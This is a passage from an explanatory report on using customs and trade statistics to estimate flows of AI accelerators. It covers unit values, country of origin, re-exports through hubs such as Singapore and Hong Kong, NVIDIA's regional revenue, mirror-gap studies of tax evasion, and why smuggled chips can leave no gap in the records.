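| Rack, $3 million | $41,700 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Rack, $4 million | $55,600 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

The result is between 9,000 and 24,000 accelerators. The AI share widens the range most, because moving it from 50% to 100% doubles every estimate. Lowering the rack price from $4 million to $3 million raises the estimate by only a third. A rack holds nine times as many accelerators as a server, but choosing one over the other changes the estimate by less than that because the price per accelerator is similar.

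The AI share could also be lower than 50%. In a country that imports mainly office servers and gaming PCs, it might be 10%, which would reduce the estimate to between 1,800 and 2,400 accelerators. For the United States, Base's *HTS 8471.50.01* lists $20.3 billion of imports in January 2026, which would contain between about 180,000 and 490,000 accelerators under the assumptions in the table.

The calculation also misses accelerator boards that arrive separately, and it counts trays that arrive without their boards as if they were full. Even an exact count of accelerators would leave the amount of computing power uncertain, because an NVIDIA B200 has more than twice the processing performance of an H200 by the export-control measure.

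### Using unit values to estimate the AI share

Analysts can estimate the AI share from unit value, which is the recorded value divided by the number of items or the weight. An AI server costs many times as much as an ordinary computer, so a shipment of ten items worth $4 million probably doesn't consist of ordinary computers. Unit values work well for individual shipment records, or for a country that imports few other machines under the same code.

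Declared value and quantity are less useful for identifying goods when they are totalled over a month. Suppose a country imports 100 AI servers at $400,000 each and 9,900 ordinary computers at $2,000 each. The AI servers account for about two-thirds of the value but only 1% of the items, and the average value per item is $5,980. That average could also come from a month of mid-priced office servers with no accelerators.

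If the analyst knows the typical price of each kind of machine, the average is enough to work out the mixture:

AI share of items = (average price − ordinary price) ÷ (AI server price − ordinary price)

With the correct prices, the formula gives 1%, or 100 AI servers. But if the analyst assumes an ordinary computer costs $3,000, the estimate falls to about 75 servers, and at $5,000 to about 25. When ordinary computers make up most of the items, a small error in their price changes the estimate a lot. Their price also changes with component costs and the mix of gaming PCs and business servers, so a rise in the average doesn't always mean more AI hardware.

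Mistaking racks for servers has little effect on the estimated number of accelerators. If the analyst assumes that each AI machine is a $3.6 million rack, the same totals give about 11 racks, which would contain roughly 800 accelerators, the same number as in the 100 servers.

Value per kilogram is useful when the form of the hardware is uncertain. A $400,000 server that weighs 200 kilograms is worth $2,000 per kilogram. A $3.6 million rack is worth nine times as much per item, but if it weighs 1,500 kilograms when packed, its value per kilogram is similar, at $2,400. An ordinary $10,000 server that weighs 25 kilograms is worth only $400 per kilogram.

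A $1,000 motherboard that weighs half a kilogram is worth $2,000 per kilogram, so value per kilogram alone cannot distinguish it from an AI server. Value per item separates the two easily. Analysts should use both measures where a country publishes them, although neither can correct a false declaration of value.

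## Origin, destination and re-export

Customs records also name a country, which matters more than the price to anyone looking for AI chips in the data. The same AI hardware can be recorded under three different countries, depending on who fills in the record. Import records usually give the country where the goods were made, export records give the country where the exporter expects them to end up, and a company's accounts may give the country where the invoice was sent.

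### Four countries for one server

Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds an AI server and sells it for $400,000 to a trading company in Singapore, which resells it for $440,000 to a data-center operator in India. Four terms describe the countries involved:

- The country of origin is where the goods were made under a stated legal rule. Here it is Taiwan.
- The country of consignment is the one that dispatched the goods to the importing country, as long as nobody sold them or changed their legal status in another country on the way.
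- The last known destination is the final country of delivery, as far as the exporter knows when the goods leave.
- The billing location is the country where the customer receives the invoice. For the Taiwanese factory, it is Singapore.

The route determines what the statistical offices record.

| | Flies directly to India | Changes planes in Singapore on a single air waybill | Clears customs in Singapore, then leaves for India after the resale |
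|---|---|---|---|
| Origin in India's records | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Consignment in India's records | Taiwan | Taiwan | Singapore |
| Destination in Taiwan's records | India, if the factory knows | India, if the factory knows | India, if the factory knows; otherwise Singapore |
| Singapore's trade statistics | Nothing | Nothing | An import and a re-export |
| Factory's billing location | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |

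India's figures by origin are the same for all three routes, so Singapore would not appear in them even if the server had spent a month in a warehouse there. The country of consignment is more useful for tracing a route, but many countries publish only the origin.

Even if the server never enters Singapore, the trading company's $40,000 margin still appears in Singapore's balance of payments. Statisticians call this kind of trade merchanting. They record the purchase as a negative export and the resale as a positive one, so the accounts show a net export of $40,000 but not that the goods were a server.

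### Where NVIDIA sends its invoices

In the quarter that ended on July 27, 2025, NVIDIA's revenue from customers who invoice in Singapore rose to $10.1 billion, according to Fortune (2025). This was 22% of total revenue, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025), as quoted by the hardware news site Wccftech. In the same passage, NVIDIA said that customers centralize their invoicing in Singapore while the products "are almost always shipped elsewhere." NVIDIA added that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the revenue from export-controlled data-center computing products billed to Singapore.

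In its filing for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025, NVIDIA (2025) switched to reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which it considered a better indication of where its revenue comes from. It also recalculated earlier quarters. The table combines that filing with NVIDIA (2026), for the quarter to April 26, and NVIDIA (2026), for the quarter to July 26.

| Customer's headquarters | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
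|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.9 billion | $39.2 billion | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $8.9 billion | $13.8 billion | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Everywhere else | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

The July 2025 quarter is useful because revenue figures exist by both billing location and customer headquarters. Companies headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only about $1 billion. Even if all of them were Singaporean, at least $9.1 billion of the $10.1 billion billed to Singapore came from companies headquartered elsewhere.

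The figures for China differ in the other direction. Fortune gives $2.8 billion in sales to customers with a billing location in China and $4.0 billion to customers headquartered there. So NVIDIA billed at least $1.2 billion of its sales to Chinese companies at addresses outside China. The gap means that neither figure measures how much NVIDIA hardware entered China, but it is not evidence of smuggling, since Chinese companies have foreign subsidiaries and the total includes gaming hardware.

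The headquarters figures don't show where goods were delivered either, and NVIDIA warns in its filings that shipping locations may differ. Its customers in Taiwan include companies that build servers for others. For the October 2025 quarter, NVIDIA estimated that 86% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The other 14% could be as much as $1.9 billion. The 86% reflects where end customers are based, but an American cloud company can put its servers in Japan.

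Revenue from Taiwanese customers more than doubled between the April and July quarters of 2026, while revenue from American customers fell. Taiwanese companies may have built many more servers, or purchasing arrangements may have changed. If an American cloud company had its Taiwanese server maker buy the accelerators it used to buy itself, billions of dollars would move from the American row of the table to the Taiwanese row, even though the servers would still go to the same building.

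The China row in NVIDIA's geographic revenue table counts sales to companies headquartered there, wherever the products are delivered. In the April 2026 quarter, it showed $4.6 billion, although NVIDIA shipped no Hopper data-center products (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China. That revenue came from other products or from deliveries elsewhere, and the table doesn't separate the two.

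In November 2026, NVIDIA announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the following quarter. The full filing, which normally contains the geographic table, was due later than usual, according to Seyfferth's *Nvidia reicht Quartalsbericht bei der SEC erst später ein* (2026).

### What counts as entering a country

Most countries base their trade statistics on United Nations recommendations. According to Kumakura, these were first issued in 1970 and revised in 1981, 1997 and 2010. UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics* still cites the 2010 edition as the standard; its final text is the United Nations' *International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (2011).

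As a general principle, a country should record goods that add to or subtract from its stock of material resources by entering or leaving its territory. A server transferred between planes in Singapore does neither, so Singapore excludes it as transit trade. The same principle excludes a rack that a manufacturer sends to a trade fair and then takes home, as well as equipment on an operating lease, which is an ordinary rental. Equipment on a financial lease counts because the lease is close to buying on credit. A company that rents servers to a foreign data center could therefore move accelerators across a border without adding to either country's trade totals.

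Goods that have landed but not cleared customs are harder to place. They may be in a bonded warehouse, where the owner pays no duty until the goods leave for the local market. They may also be in a free zone, an area where companies can store goods or manufacture with them under similar terms. The recommendations describe two ways to treat these places:

- Under the general trade system, a country's statistical territory is its whole economic territory, including warehouses and free zones. Goods count as imports when they arrive.
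- Under the special trade system, the statistical territory is smaller. In the strict version, goods count only when they enter free circulation, meaning that the owner can use or sell them without customs restrictions. A relaxed version also counts goods that enter factories in free zones or arrive for processing under customs supervision.

The United Nations recommends the general system. Suppose 100 servers worth $400,000 each arrive at a bonded warehouse in March. The owner releases 60 to a local data center in May and sends the other 40 abroad in June at the same price.

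| Month | General system | Strict special system |
|---|---|---|
| March | $40 million of imports | Nothing |
| May | Nothing | $24 million of imports |
| June | $16 million of re-exports | Nothing |
| Imports minus exports | $24 million | $24 million |

Both systems correctly measure what stayed in the country, but only the general system records the 40 servers that passed through. The special system is therefore poorly suited to monitoring a hub, where the servers passing through are the ones of interest. The United States publishes imports on both bases, as "general imports" and "imports for consumption", so analysts comparing American figures with another country's need to use the matching series.

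The United Nations recommends recording the country of consignment for imports alongside the country of origin, but only encourages recording it for exports. Using origin for imports and destination for exports makes sense for each country, since duties depend on where goods come from and exporters want to know their final markets. However, the two records of one sale can name different countries even when both are correct, which complicates any comparison of mirror data. Taiwan adds a practical difficulty because UN Comtrade lists its trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified" rather than by name.

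Re-exports are foreign goods exported in essentially the same state in which they arrived. Countries should include them in total exports and also report them separately, but not all do.

Since February 2026, the US government has licensed H200 sales to China, with an inspection in the United States on the way. These sales would be re-exports of this kind. If both American and Chinese statisticians followed the recommendations, the United States would record an H200 made in Taiwan as an import from Taiwan, then as a re-export to China. China would record an import of Taiwanese origin, with the United States as the country of consignment, so its figures by origin would not show the American part of the trade. As of its filing for the April 2026 quarter, NVIDIA had earned nothing from the program and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

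### Re-exports through Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong and Singapore both separate re-exports from domestic exports, and their figures are among the most detailed that any trading hub publishes.

Hong Kong is a separate customs territory from mainland China and keeps its own trade statistics. It treats goods as re-exports if no manufacturing process there has permanently changed their shape, nature, form or utility. Re-exports make up nearly all of its exports. Its statisticians also cross-tabulate them by origin and destination, which few other places do. An analyst can therefore separate Taiwanese computers re-exported to mainland China from those re-exported to Vietnam.

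Singapore uses a similar definition, under which repacking, sorting or relabeling goods doesn't make them Singaporean. Its best-known monthly figure, non-oil domestic exports, omits re-exports. An AI server that entered Singapore from Taiwan and left unchanged would be counted only in the separate series on re-exports.

Both places leave out of their trade statistics any cargo that only changes ships or planes under a single transport document from one foreign port to another. This follows the UN principle, but it gives traders some control over what appears in the published figures. If a company ships servers from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then writes new documents for the onward journey, Hong Kong records an import and a re-export, but it records neither if the company books the whole journey at the start. Customs officers may still have a cargo manifest for that shipment, but the published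 totals don't include data from manifests.

Singapore's and Hong Kong's trade statistics also exclude sales that local companies arrange between two other countries, unless the goods physically pass through. This explains how NVIDIA could bill $10.1 billion to Singapore in a quarter without a matching flow of hardware through the port.

Even the goods in the re-export figures can't be traced from import to final destination. The tables don't link particular imports to particular re-exports, and the re-export value includes the trader's profit. The destination is the one the exporter declared. If the buyer there sends the servers on to a third country, Hong Kong's figures don't change.

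### How officials decide where a server was made

Origin is easy to determine when one country makes the whole product. Most AI servers combine parts from several countries, so their origin depends on why it is being determined. Preferential rules of origin determine which goods get lower duties under a trade agreement. Non-preferential rules are used for other purposes, including applying extra duties to goods from a particular country. World Trade Organization members agreed in 1994 to negotiate common non-preferential rules but have never completed them.

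When more than one country contributes to a product, its non-preferential origin is normally the last country that substantially transformed it. Some countries test for this by requiring a change of tariff code, others by requiring a minimum share of local value or a particular manufacturing process. These tests can give different results for the same product. For example, a factory in Vietnam might mount Taiwanese processors on boards, with the processors making up 90% of each board's value. The goods move out of the heading for chips (8542), so Vietnam could be the origin under a rule based on tariff codes, but not under one that required 40% local value.

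To decide a product's origin for extra duties such as those on Chinese goods, American officials consider whether the work done on it produced an article with a new name, character or use. They follow a 1982 court decision, *Texas Instruments Inc. v. United States*, and don't apply a fixed percentage threshold. Importers ask for rulings because the outcome is a matter of judgment, based on all the evidence.

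### Two origins for one GB300 rack

On March 16, 2026, a customs broker asked for such a ruling on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack on behalf of Pegatron Technology Texas, part of a Taiwanese electronics group. The company planned to assemble the racks in Mexico and import them into the United States. It wanted to know their country of origin and whether they qualified for the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA).

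According to the request, the components came from China, Taiwan and Vietnam. The 18 compute trays arrived in Mexico as finished Taiwanese products. Workers there would install them in a rack with a cooling manifold, fill the manifold with coolant, and add the power module and network switch. They would then connect the cables, test the rack and pack it for shipment.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection replied on March 31 that the rack was still Taiwanese for the purposes of trade remedies, which are extra duties such as those on Chinese goods. It reasoned that the trays gave the rack its character because they did the essential processing, and that the work in Mexico did not turn them into a new and different article. The rack is therefore not subject to the duties on Chinese goods, despite its Chinese components.

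The trays and the rack share subheading 8471.50, so the assembly does not change the code. The agency concluded that the rack did not appear to meet the trade agreement's ordinary origin criteria. However, the agreement also lists a few goods that count as North American whenever they enter the United States from Mexico or Canada. The list includes "digital processing units" under 8471.50, and the agency found that both the trays and the rack fit that description.

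The same rack is therefore Taiwanese for one purpose and North American for another. North American status is very weak evidence of where goods were made. In August 2020, U.S. Customs and Border Protection had applied the same list to computer equipment made in China. The equipment went to Mexico, where a contractor provided logistical services, and the agency treated it as North American when it went on to the United States. The agency addressed the extra duties on Chinese goods in a separate letter, *Section 301 Measures; Chinese Origin; USMCA* (2020).

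The preference had limited value for Pegatron, because the ordinary duty on the rack was already zero and the agency did not rule on any additional duties or fees. The ruling is also narrow, because the agency accepted the importer's statement that the trays were Taiwanese and did not examine how the factory in Taiwan had made them. The analysis could have been different if workers in Mexico had installed the accelerator boards in the trays. The agency also revises its conclusions, and in *Modification of NY N303338, dated March 20, 2019; Section 301 Measures* (2024) it modified a five-year-old ruling that had named Mexico as the origin of a computer server cabinet.

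If an importer declares the origin used for trade remedies, American statistics will record the rack as an import from Taiwan, even though it was built in a Mexican factory and arrived from Mexico. If the importer declares Mexico instead, the statistics will record the rack's full value under Mexico.

### Counting the same accelerators twice

The ruling also explains why it is unsafe to add up exports from different countries. The earlier example used $3 million of Taiwanese trays that became a $3.6 million rack in Mexico. With Taiwan as the declared origin throughout, and leaving out freight, the four records are:

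| Record | Partner country | Value | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | Mexico | $3.0 million | 72 |
| Mexico's imports | Taiwan | $3.0 million | 72 |
| Mexico's exports | United States | $3.6 million | 72 |
| US imports | Taiwan | $3.6 million | 72 |

Adding the exports counts the 72 accelerators twice, giving 144. Adding the imports also double-counts them, though less obviously. Both countries list Taiwan as their partner, and their combined imports are more than twice what Taiwan exported.

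Counting only finished computers removes some of this double counting, because bare processors and accelerator boards usually cross borders under other codes before they go into a server. The trays in the rack are still counted twice, since they were already computers when they left Taiwan.

Subtracting re-exports may not remove the double count from the total either, because Mexico could reasonably record the rack as a domestic export. The rack is a foreign good by the American reasoning, but it is no longer in the state in which the trays arrived.

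The size of the error depends on how many borders each accelerator crosses under the codes in use, because adding the exports counts it once per crossing. If 4,000 of 10,000 accelerators cross one border, 4,000 cross two and 2,000 cross three, the total would be 18,000, which is 80% too high.

Imports minus exports is the better measure for a single country. In the Mexican example, 72 accelerators enter and 72 leave, so the balance is correctly zero. In dollars, the balance is minus $600,000, because the rack's export price was higher than the trays' import price.

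In a hub, that price difference can hide most of the hardware that stays. Suppose a country imports 500 AI servers at $400,000 each, for $200 million, and re-exports 450 of them at $440,000 each, for $198 million. Fifty servers remain, but the $2 million balance equals the import value of only five. An analyst who knew that traders had added 10% could revalue the re-exports at $180 million and find all 50. An analyst who guessed 5% would estimate about 29.

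## What a gap between two countries' figures can show

Two countries' figures for the same AI hardware usually disagree, even after an analyst has matched codes and allowed for freight and re-exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could a late arrival, a coding dispute or a typing mistake. Economists have studied such gaps for decades, mostly to find tax evasion, and only some of their methods work for export controls.

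### The parts of a mirror gap

For a given code, period and pair of countries, the mirror gap is:

Mirror gap = importer's recorded value − exporter's recorded value

A positive gap means the importing country recorded more. Studies often express the gap as a percentage, which depends on the figure they divide by. If the exporter recorded $100 million and the importer $150 million, the gap is 50% of the exporter's figure but 33% of the importer's.

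The gap is the sum of seven parts:

Mirror gap = freight and insurance + timing + classification + origin and re-exports + confidentiality + error + false declaration

| Part | How it arises | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Import values normally include them and export values don't | Positive |
| Timing | Goods leave in December and arrive in January, or wait for months in a customs warehouse | Negative in the first year, positive in the next |
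| Classification | The two countries use different codes for the same goods | Either, with an opposite gap under another code |
| Origin and re-exports | The importer records the country of manufacture, while the exporter records the destination | Either |
| Confidentiality | A statistical office withholds a product or partner to protect a company's business | Either |
| Error | Someone enters the wrong quantity, currency or country | Either |
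| False declaration | A trader deliberately misstates the goods, value or partner country | Either, or none if both declarations match |

Analysts can observe only the total gap, so they estimate the parts they know something about and subtract them. The remainder combines errors, false declarations and the analysts' own mistakes in estimating the parts they subtracted. Parts with opposite signs can also cancel out, so there may be a false declaration even when the two figures agree.

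### A large gap with ordinary causes

Suppose Singapore records $500 million of exports to India under 8471.50, the code for servers, and India records $180 million of imports from Singapore. The gap is −$320 million, and nearly two-thirds of the goods seem to have disappeared. The table works from Singapore's figure toward India's.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Singapore's recorded exports to India | $500 million |
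| Servers made in Taiwan, which India records under Taiwan | −$260 million |
| Net effect of shipments in transit at the start and end of the year | −$30 million |
| Boards that India records under another code | −$20 million |
| Freight and insurance, at 1% of the remaining $190 million | +$2 million |
| Expected Indian figure | $192 million |
| India's recorded imports from Singapore | $180 million |
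| Unexplained | −$12 million |

Ordinary causes account for 96% of the gap. The remaining $12 million would buy about 30 AI servers, enough to interest an investigator, but that figure depends heavily on the estimated value of the Taiwanese servers. If they were worth $272 million instead of $260 million, an error of less than 5%, ordinary causes would explain the whole gap. If they were worth $248 million, the unexplained amount would double.

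The largest correction in this example requires data on Singapore's re-exports to India, broken down by country of origin. According to the OECD, only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and about 20% also report the origin.

### How far apart the records usually are

Large gaps between trading partners' figures are normal. Morgenstern (1963) devoted a chapter of *On the accuracy of economic observations* to foreign trade statistics and used these gaps as one of his main examples of unreliable data. He argued that most economic figures are by-products of administration, which leaves them open to deliberate misstatement and shifting categories. Trade figures compiled from customs declarations have both weaknesses.

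A later study, *On the accuracy of international foreign trade statistics (1909-1935)*, questions his pessimism. It argues that comparing two countries at a time tests only whether they assign trade to the right partner. A country that records a Taiwanese server under Singapore still has the correct total. When the study compared countries' total trade with the sum of their partners' records, the results were more encouraging.

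An analyst could apply the same approach to AI hardware by comparing China's total server imports with all other countries' recorded exports of servers to China. This would reduce some of the confusion caused by disagreements about the partner country, but it would still miss any server that nobody declared.

The quality of the records also varies by region and by level of detail. In the World Bank paper *On the accuracy of economic observations*, Yeats examined trade among 36 African countries and judged the official figures almost useless for most research and policy work. *BACI*, by Gaulier and Zignago (2010), describes a trade database built by the French economics institute CEPII and reports that at the six-digit level, the two records of a trade flow differ by more than 100% in over half of cases.

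The broad product groups that include AI hardware had large gaps before the chip controls of 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *What's the Difference?* (2018) found that five groups accounted for nearly 90% of the 2016 discrepancy in China's exports to the United States. Electrical machinery, which includes chips, had the largest gap, and machinery, which includes computers, had the second largest.

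Re-exports alone can create a gap of billions of dollars between two countries' figures for chip trade. The OECD found that US figures for semiconductor exports to Mexico in 2024 differed by about $10.2 billion from Mexico's figures for semiconductor imports from the United States. The United States had imported many of the chips before sending them on, so Mexico recorded them as imports from the countries where they were made.

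### What officials could explain

American and Chinese officials have tried to reconcile their figures using detailed data from both sides. *The Second Phase Report on the Statistical Discrepancy of Merchandise Trade* (2012), by the US Department of Commerce, the US Trade Representative and China's commerce ministry, covers 2008 to 2010. The table gives the results for 2010.

| | Chinese exports to the US | US exports to China |
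|---|---|---|
| Exporter's published figure | $283.3 billion | $91.9 billion |
| Importer's published figure | $364.9 billion | $102.1 billion |
| Published gap | $81.7 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Gap after corrections | $27.3 billion | $12.1 billion |

For Chinese exports, three corrections made up most of the adjustment. The officials attributed $22.1 billion of the gap to markups by intermediaries on goods that traveled directly to the United States, $20.5 billion to trade through Hong Kong, and $17.5 billion to trade through other places. These corrections reduced the gap by about two-thirds, to 7.5% of the American figure.

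The corrections widened the gap for exports from the United States to China, the direction that matters more for chip controls. The officials lowered China's figure by about $5.1 billion to remove freight and insurance. But they lowered the American figure by $6.1 billion for re-exports, and by smaller amounts for repairs and differences in territory. The remaining gap was about 12% of China's recorded imports from the United States. The officials lacked the data to correct for timing or trade through third countries in this direction.

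More than a decade before the chip controls, China recorded importing billions of dollars more in American goods than the United States recorded exporting to China. A similar gap today would be weak evidence of smuggling unless it were unusually large for the product or had appeared suddenly.

### Looking for false declarations

Some economists avoid the problem of explaining the whole gap by asking whether it is larger where traders have more to gain from lying. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, applied this idea to Hong Kong's exports to mainland China in 1998. Their main sample contains 1,663 products. For each one, they calculated:

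Evasion gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

A larger number means that more value is missing from China's records, so the sign is the reverse of the one used above. Each extra percentage point of combined tariff and value-added tax (VAT) on a product was associated with a gap about 3% larger.

The average gap alone would have been misleading. It was negative, meaning that China tended to record more than Hong Kong did, apparently because Chinese customs counted some goods from elsewhere as Hong Kong goods. Fisman and Wei argued that this error should be unrelated to a product's tax rate, since the same rate applied whichever route the goods took. The error could therefore distort the average gap without creating the link between gaps and tax rates.

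In 1996, for example, Chinese tax rates on similar kinds of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average. The gap between the two countries' figures was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. After China introduced uniform rates in 1997, that difference fell to about 3%.

Most of the goods had arrived, but importers had described highly taxed products as similar products with lower taxes. There was some evidence that they also understated prices. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for the relabeling, they found no evidence that importers understated the total quantity. Even a gap caused by fraud may therefore involve goods that arrived where the exporter said they were going.

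In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei studied trade routes instead of mirror gaps, using data on exports from 29 countries to mainland China between 1996 and 2001. About 23% of the goods passed through Hong Kong, although this route offered no legal tax advantage. In their main estimate, each extra percentage point of Chinese tariff raised the share of a product that went through Hong Kong by 0.29 percentage points. At the average tariff of 19%, that comes to 5.5 percentage points, and they concluded that evasion explained almost a quarter of the indirect trade.

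That conclusion depends on which estimate one uses. Comparing each product only with itself over time reduces the effect to 0.11, which would explain about 9% of the indirect trade. The evidence that the pattern exists is more convincing than the estimate of its size. An earlier draft, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, used Singapore as a comparison because it offered less scope for evasion, and found no such correlation there.

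### Two explanations for the same gap

Mirror gaps are hard to interpret partly because a trader can lie to both governments for different reasons. Ferrantino, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Avoidance Behaviors of Exporters and Importers*, built a model of Chinese exports to the United States in which traders choose what to tell each customs office separately:

Gap ÷ true price = (overstatement to US customs + understatement to Chinese customs) ÷ true price

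Traders weigh the gain from each misstatement against the likely penalty. Chinese VAT encouraged exporters to declare less than they sold, which widened the gap between Chinese and American figures, while American tariffs encouraged importers to declare less than they bought, which narrowed it. Corporate income taxes and limits on moving money into and out of China could also give traders a reason to overstate or understate their trade.

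This helps explain why American figures were higher overall but Chinese figures were higher in more than 40% of six-digit product categories. The published version, *Evasion Behaviors of Exporters and Importers* (2012), attributes about two-thirds of the discrepancy in direct trade to exporters avoiding VAT. It estimates that they avoided $6.5 billion in VAT between 2002 and 2008. Evasion of American tariffs cost the US government about $2 billion over the same period and reduced the discrepancy.

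The official reconciliation instead attributed the gap in much of the same direct trade to legitimate markups by intermediaries. Both explanations can be partly right. A company that understates its price to Chinese customs leaves the same two figures in the records as an intermediary that buys goods and resells them at a profit. The strongest evidence for evasion is that the gap varied with tax rates, since there is no obvious reason for ordinary markups to do so.

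The US-China gap shrank after the United States raised tariffs in 2018. According to Clark and Wong (2021), American import figures fell more sharply than Chinese export figures, probably because American importers under-reported to avoid tariffs and Chinese exporters had new tax incentives to report more. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, estimated that the gap had shrunk by $88 billion by the end of 2020, with $55 billion of the change due to tariff evasion and $12 billion due to changes in how Chinese exporters reported.

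A shrinking gap therefore indicated more evasion. More recently, Particle.news' *Record $112 Billion Trade Gap Signals Surge in U.S.–China Tariff Evasion* reported that analysts saw a record gap between U.S. and Chinese figures as a sign that importers were widely underpaying duties.

### The dispute over illicit money

Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group, uses mirror gaps to estimate trade misinvoicing, in which companies falsify invoices to move money across borders. In one example, an importer buys goods worth $100 each but submits an invoice for $120. The exporter then transfers the extra $20 to a foreign bank account. The group accepts that exact estimates are difficult, but considers its figures good enough to show policymakers how serious the problem is.

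Its method removes an estimate of freight and insurance before measuring the value gap, but freight is only one of the ordinary causes of such gaps. A correction for freight would leave almost unchanged the $10.2 billion gap in semiconductors between the United States and Mexico, which the OECD attributes to re-exports.

Misinvoicing can also exceed the remaining gap. In the example above, if the exporter also declares $120 to its own customs office, the two records match and the fraud leaves no gap. Because a measured gap can be much larger or much smaller than the amount of false invoicing, its size alone is a poor guide to illicit money or missing chips.

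### Why tax studies are a weak guide to AI chips

Most countries that trade heavily in computer hardware have abolished ordinary duties on much of it under a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology. A trader therefore often has no tariff to evade, although VAT and special duties can still apply. Fisman and Wei found that higher taxes had no effect on the gap for products fully exempt from import tariffs. Fisman and colleagues also found no significant effect on routes for products almost always exempt.

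Tariff evasion should cause smaller gaps in duty-free hardware, so an unexplained gap in servers is somewhat more suspicious than one in furniture. But without differing tariffs, an analyst can't check whether gaps grow with the tax rate, the pattern that made the tax studies strong evidence. Fisman and Wei could compare more than a thousand products with dozens of tax rates, while an analyst of chip controls has only a few relevant codes, each of which mixes controlled and uncontrolled goods.

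Chip smugglers are also likely to misreport differently from tariff evaders. A tariff evader wants the importing country to record too little, whereas a chip smuggler usually has more to hide from the exporting country. Smuggling would then make the importing country's figure the larger one, as ordinary freight charges also would.

The closest equivalent to the tax studies would be to compare gaps before and after a new control, with similar uncontrolled goods as a baseline. But Nvidia's newer products, a boom in data-center construction or a change in the country of assembly could affect trade recorded under the controlled codes at the same time.

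### How statisticians merge the two records

Economists who need one figure for each trade flow use databases that reconcile the two records. In CEPII's method, Gaulier and Zignago first estimate freight from the distance between the countries, whether they share a border or are landlocked, and the product's typical value by weight. They estimate an average margin of about 3.3%, but these factors explain at most 2% of the variation in the ratio between the two records.

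They then judge how reliable each country's records are. For each flow, they calculate:

Reporting distance = |ln(exporter's figure ÷ importer's figure)|

A statistical model separates the part of this distance associated with each country from the parts associated with the product and year. Otherwise, a careful country that trades mainly in products with frequent coding errors would look unreliable. The more reliable country gets more weight in the final average:

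Reconciled value = w × exporter's figure + (1 − w) × importer's figure

If the exporter recorded $100 million, the importer recorded $140 million after the freight correction, and the exporter's weight is 0.75, the database gives $110 million.

The OECD corrects for more of the known causes of these gaps before it averages the two countries' figures. Fortanier (2017), then head of its trade statistics section, describes an early version that adjusted for freight, confidential trade, Hong Kong's re-exports and obvious coding errors. It then weighted countries by a "Symmetry Index", the share of a country's trade for which the two records differ by no more than 10% of their sum. Figures of $100 million and $120 million would count toward that share, because they differ by $20 million and the limit is 10% of $220 million, or $22 million.

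Correcting for trade that passes through Hong Kong is unusually effective because Hong Kong keeps detailed records. In 2011, China recorded nearly $5 billion of exports to the United States under 8517.62, the code that includes network switches, while the United States recorded nearly $9 billion of imports from China. Hong Kong separately recorded $1.9 billion of Chinese goods going to the United States. Attributing the American imports that came through Hong Kong to Hong Kong instead of China cut the gap almost in half.

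In its newer dataset, the OECD also identifies re-exports from other countries and reassigns them to the countries that produced the goods. The re-exports it identified totaled about $905 billion in 2024, or 4% of world exports. Where countries don't report re-exports, it infers them from matching gaps, such as a shortfall with one partner that resembles a surplus with another.

These databases are useful for estimating how much hardware countries trade but poorly suited to finding diversion, because averaging removes the differences that an investigator wants to examine. The OECD's method could also treat a smuggling route through a hub as ordinary re-export trade, since the two can produce the same pattern. The original figures are a better starting point for an investigation, with the reconciled ones used as a check.

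### From a gap to diverted chips

An argument that a mirror gap reveals diverted AI chips depends on six premises:

1. The two figures cover the same trade. They often don't, unless the analyst has matched the partner countries, codes, months and treatment of free zones.
2. Ordinary causes can't explain the gap. The analyst can usually only estimate them, and a small error in a large correction can exceed the remainder. A gap that appears just after a new export control is more suspicious than an old one, but taxes and supply chains can change at the same time.
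3. The remainder is deliberate. A clerk who enters 100 servers instead of ten, at $400,000 each, creates a false gap of $36 million.
4. The lie concerned where the goods went. Traders also falsify prices to avoid tax or move money, which leaves the number of machines unchanged. Comparing quantities as well as values can help here, if both countries count the same units.
5. The goods were controlled accelerators. The tariff code doesn't show this, so the analyst needs product names or convincing unit values.
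6. The shipment broke the law. The exporter may have had a license or not needed one, and published totals don't show which.

Uncertainty accumulates with each premise. An analyst who is 80% confident in each one, assuming the earlier ones are true, would be only 26% confident in the conclusion. Evidence from outside the trade totals, such as a shipping record that lists an accelerator, can increase confidence in several premises at once.

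### Diversion that leaves no gap

The absence of a gap is equally weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Suppose a factory in Taiwan sells 100 AI servers to a company in Thailand for $40 million. Both sides declare the sale honestly, and their records differ only by the $400,000 cost of freight and insurance. The Thai company then illegally sends the servers to China.

What the records contain depends on how the smugglers handle the second journey. The table leaves out freight.

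| How the smugglers declare the second journey | Thai exports to China | Chinese imports | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To neither country | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| To both, as Thai power supplies | $40 million of power supplies | $40 million of power supplies from Thailand | None |
| To China only, as Thai servers | Nothing | $40 million of servers from Thailand | $40 million between Thailand and China |
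| To China only, as Taiwanese servers | Nothing | $40 million of servers from Taiwan | $40 million between Taiwan and China |

If the smugglers avoid customs on both sides, the first journey appears correctly in both countries' records and the second appears in neither. All the published figures match even though all 100 servers have gone to China. The figures also match if the smugglers make consistent false declarations on both sides.

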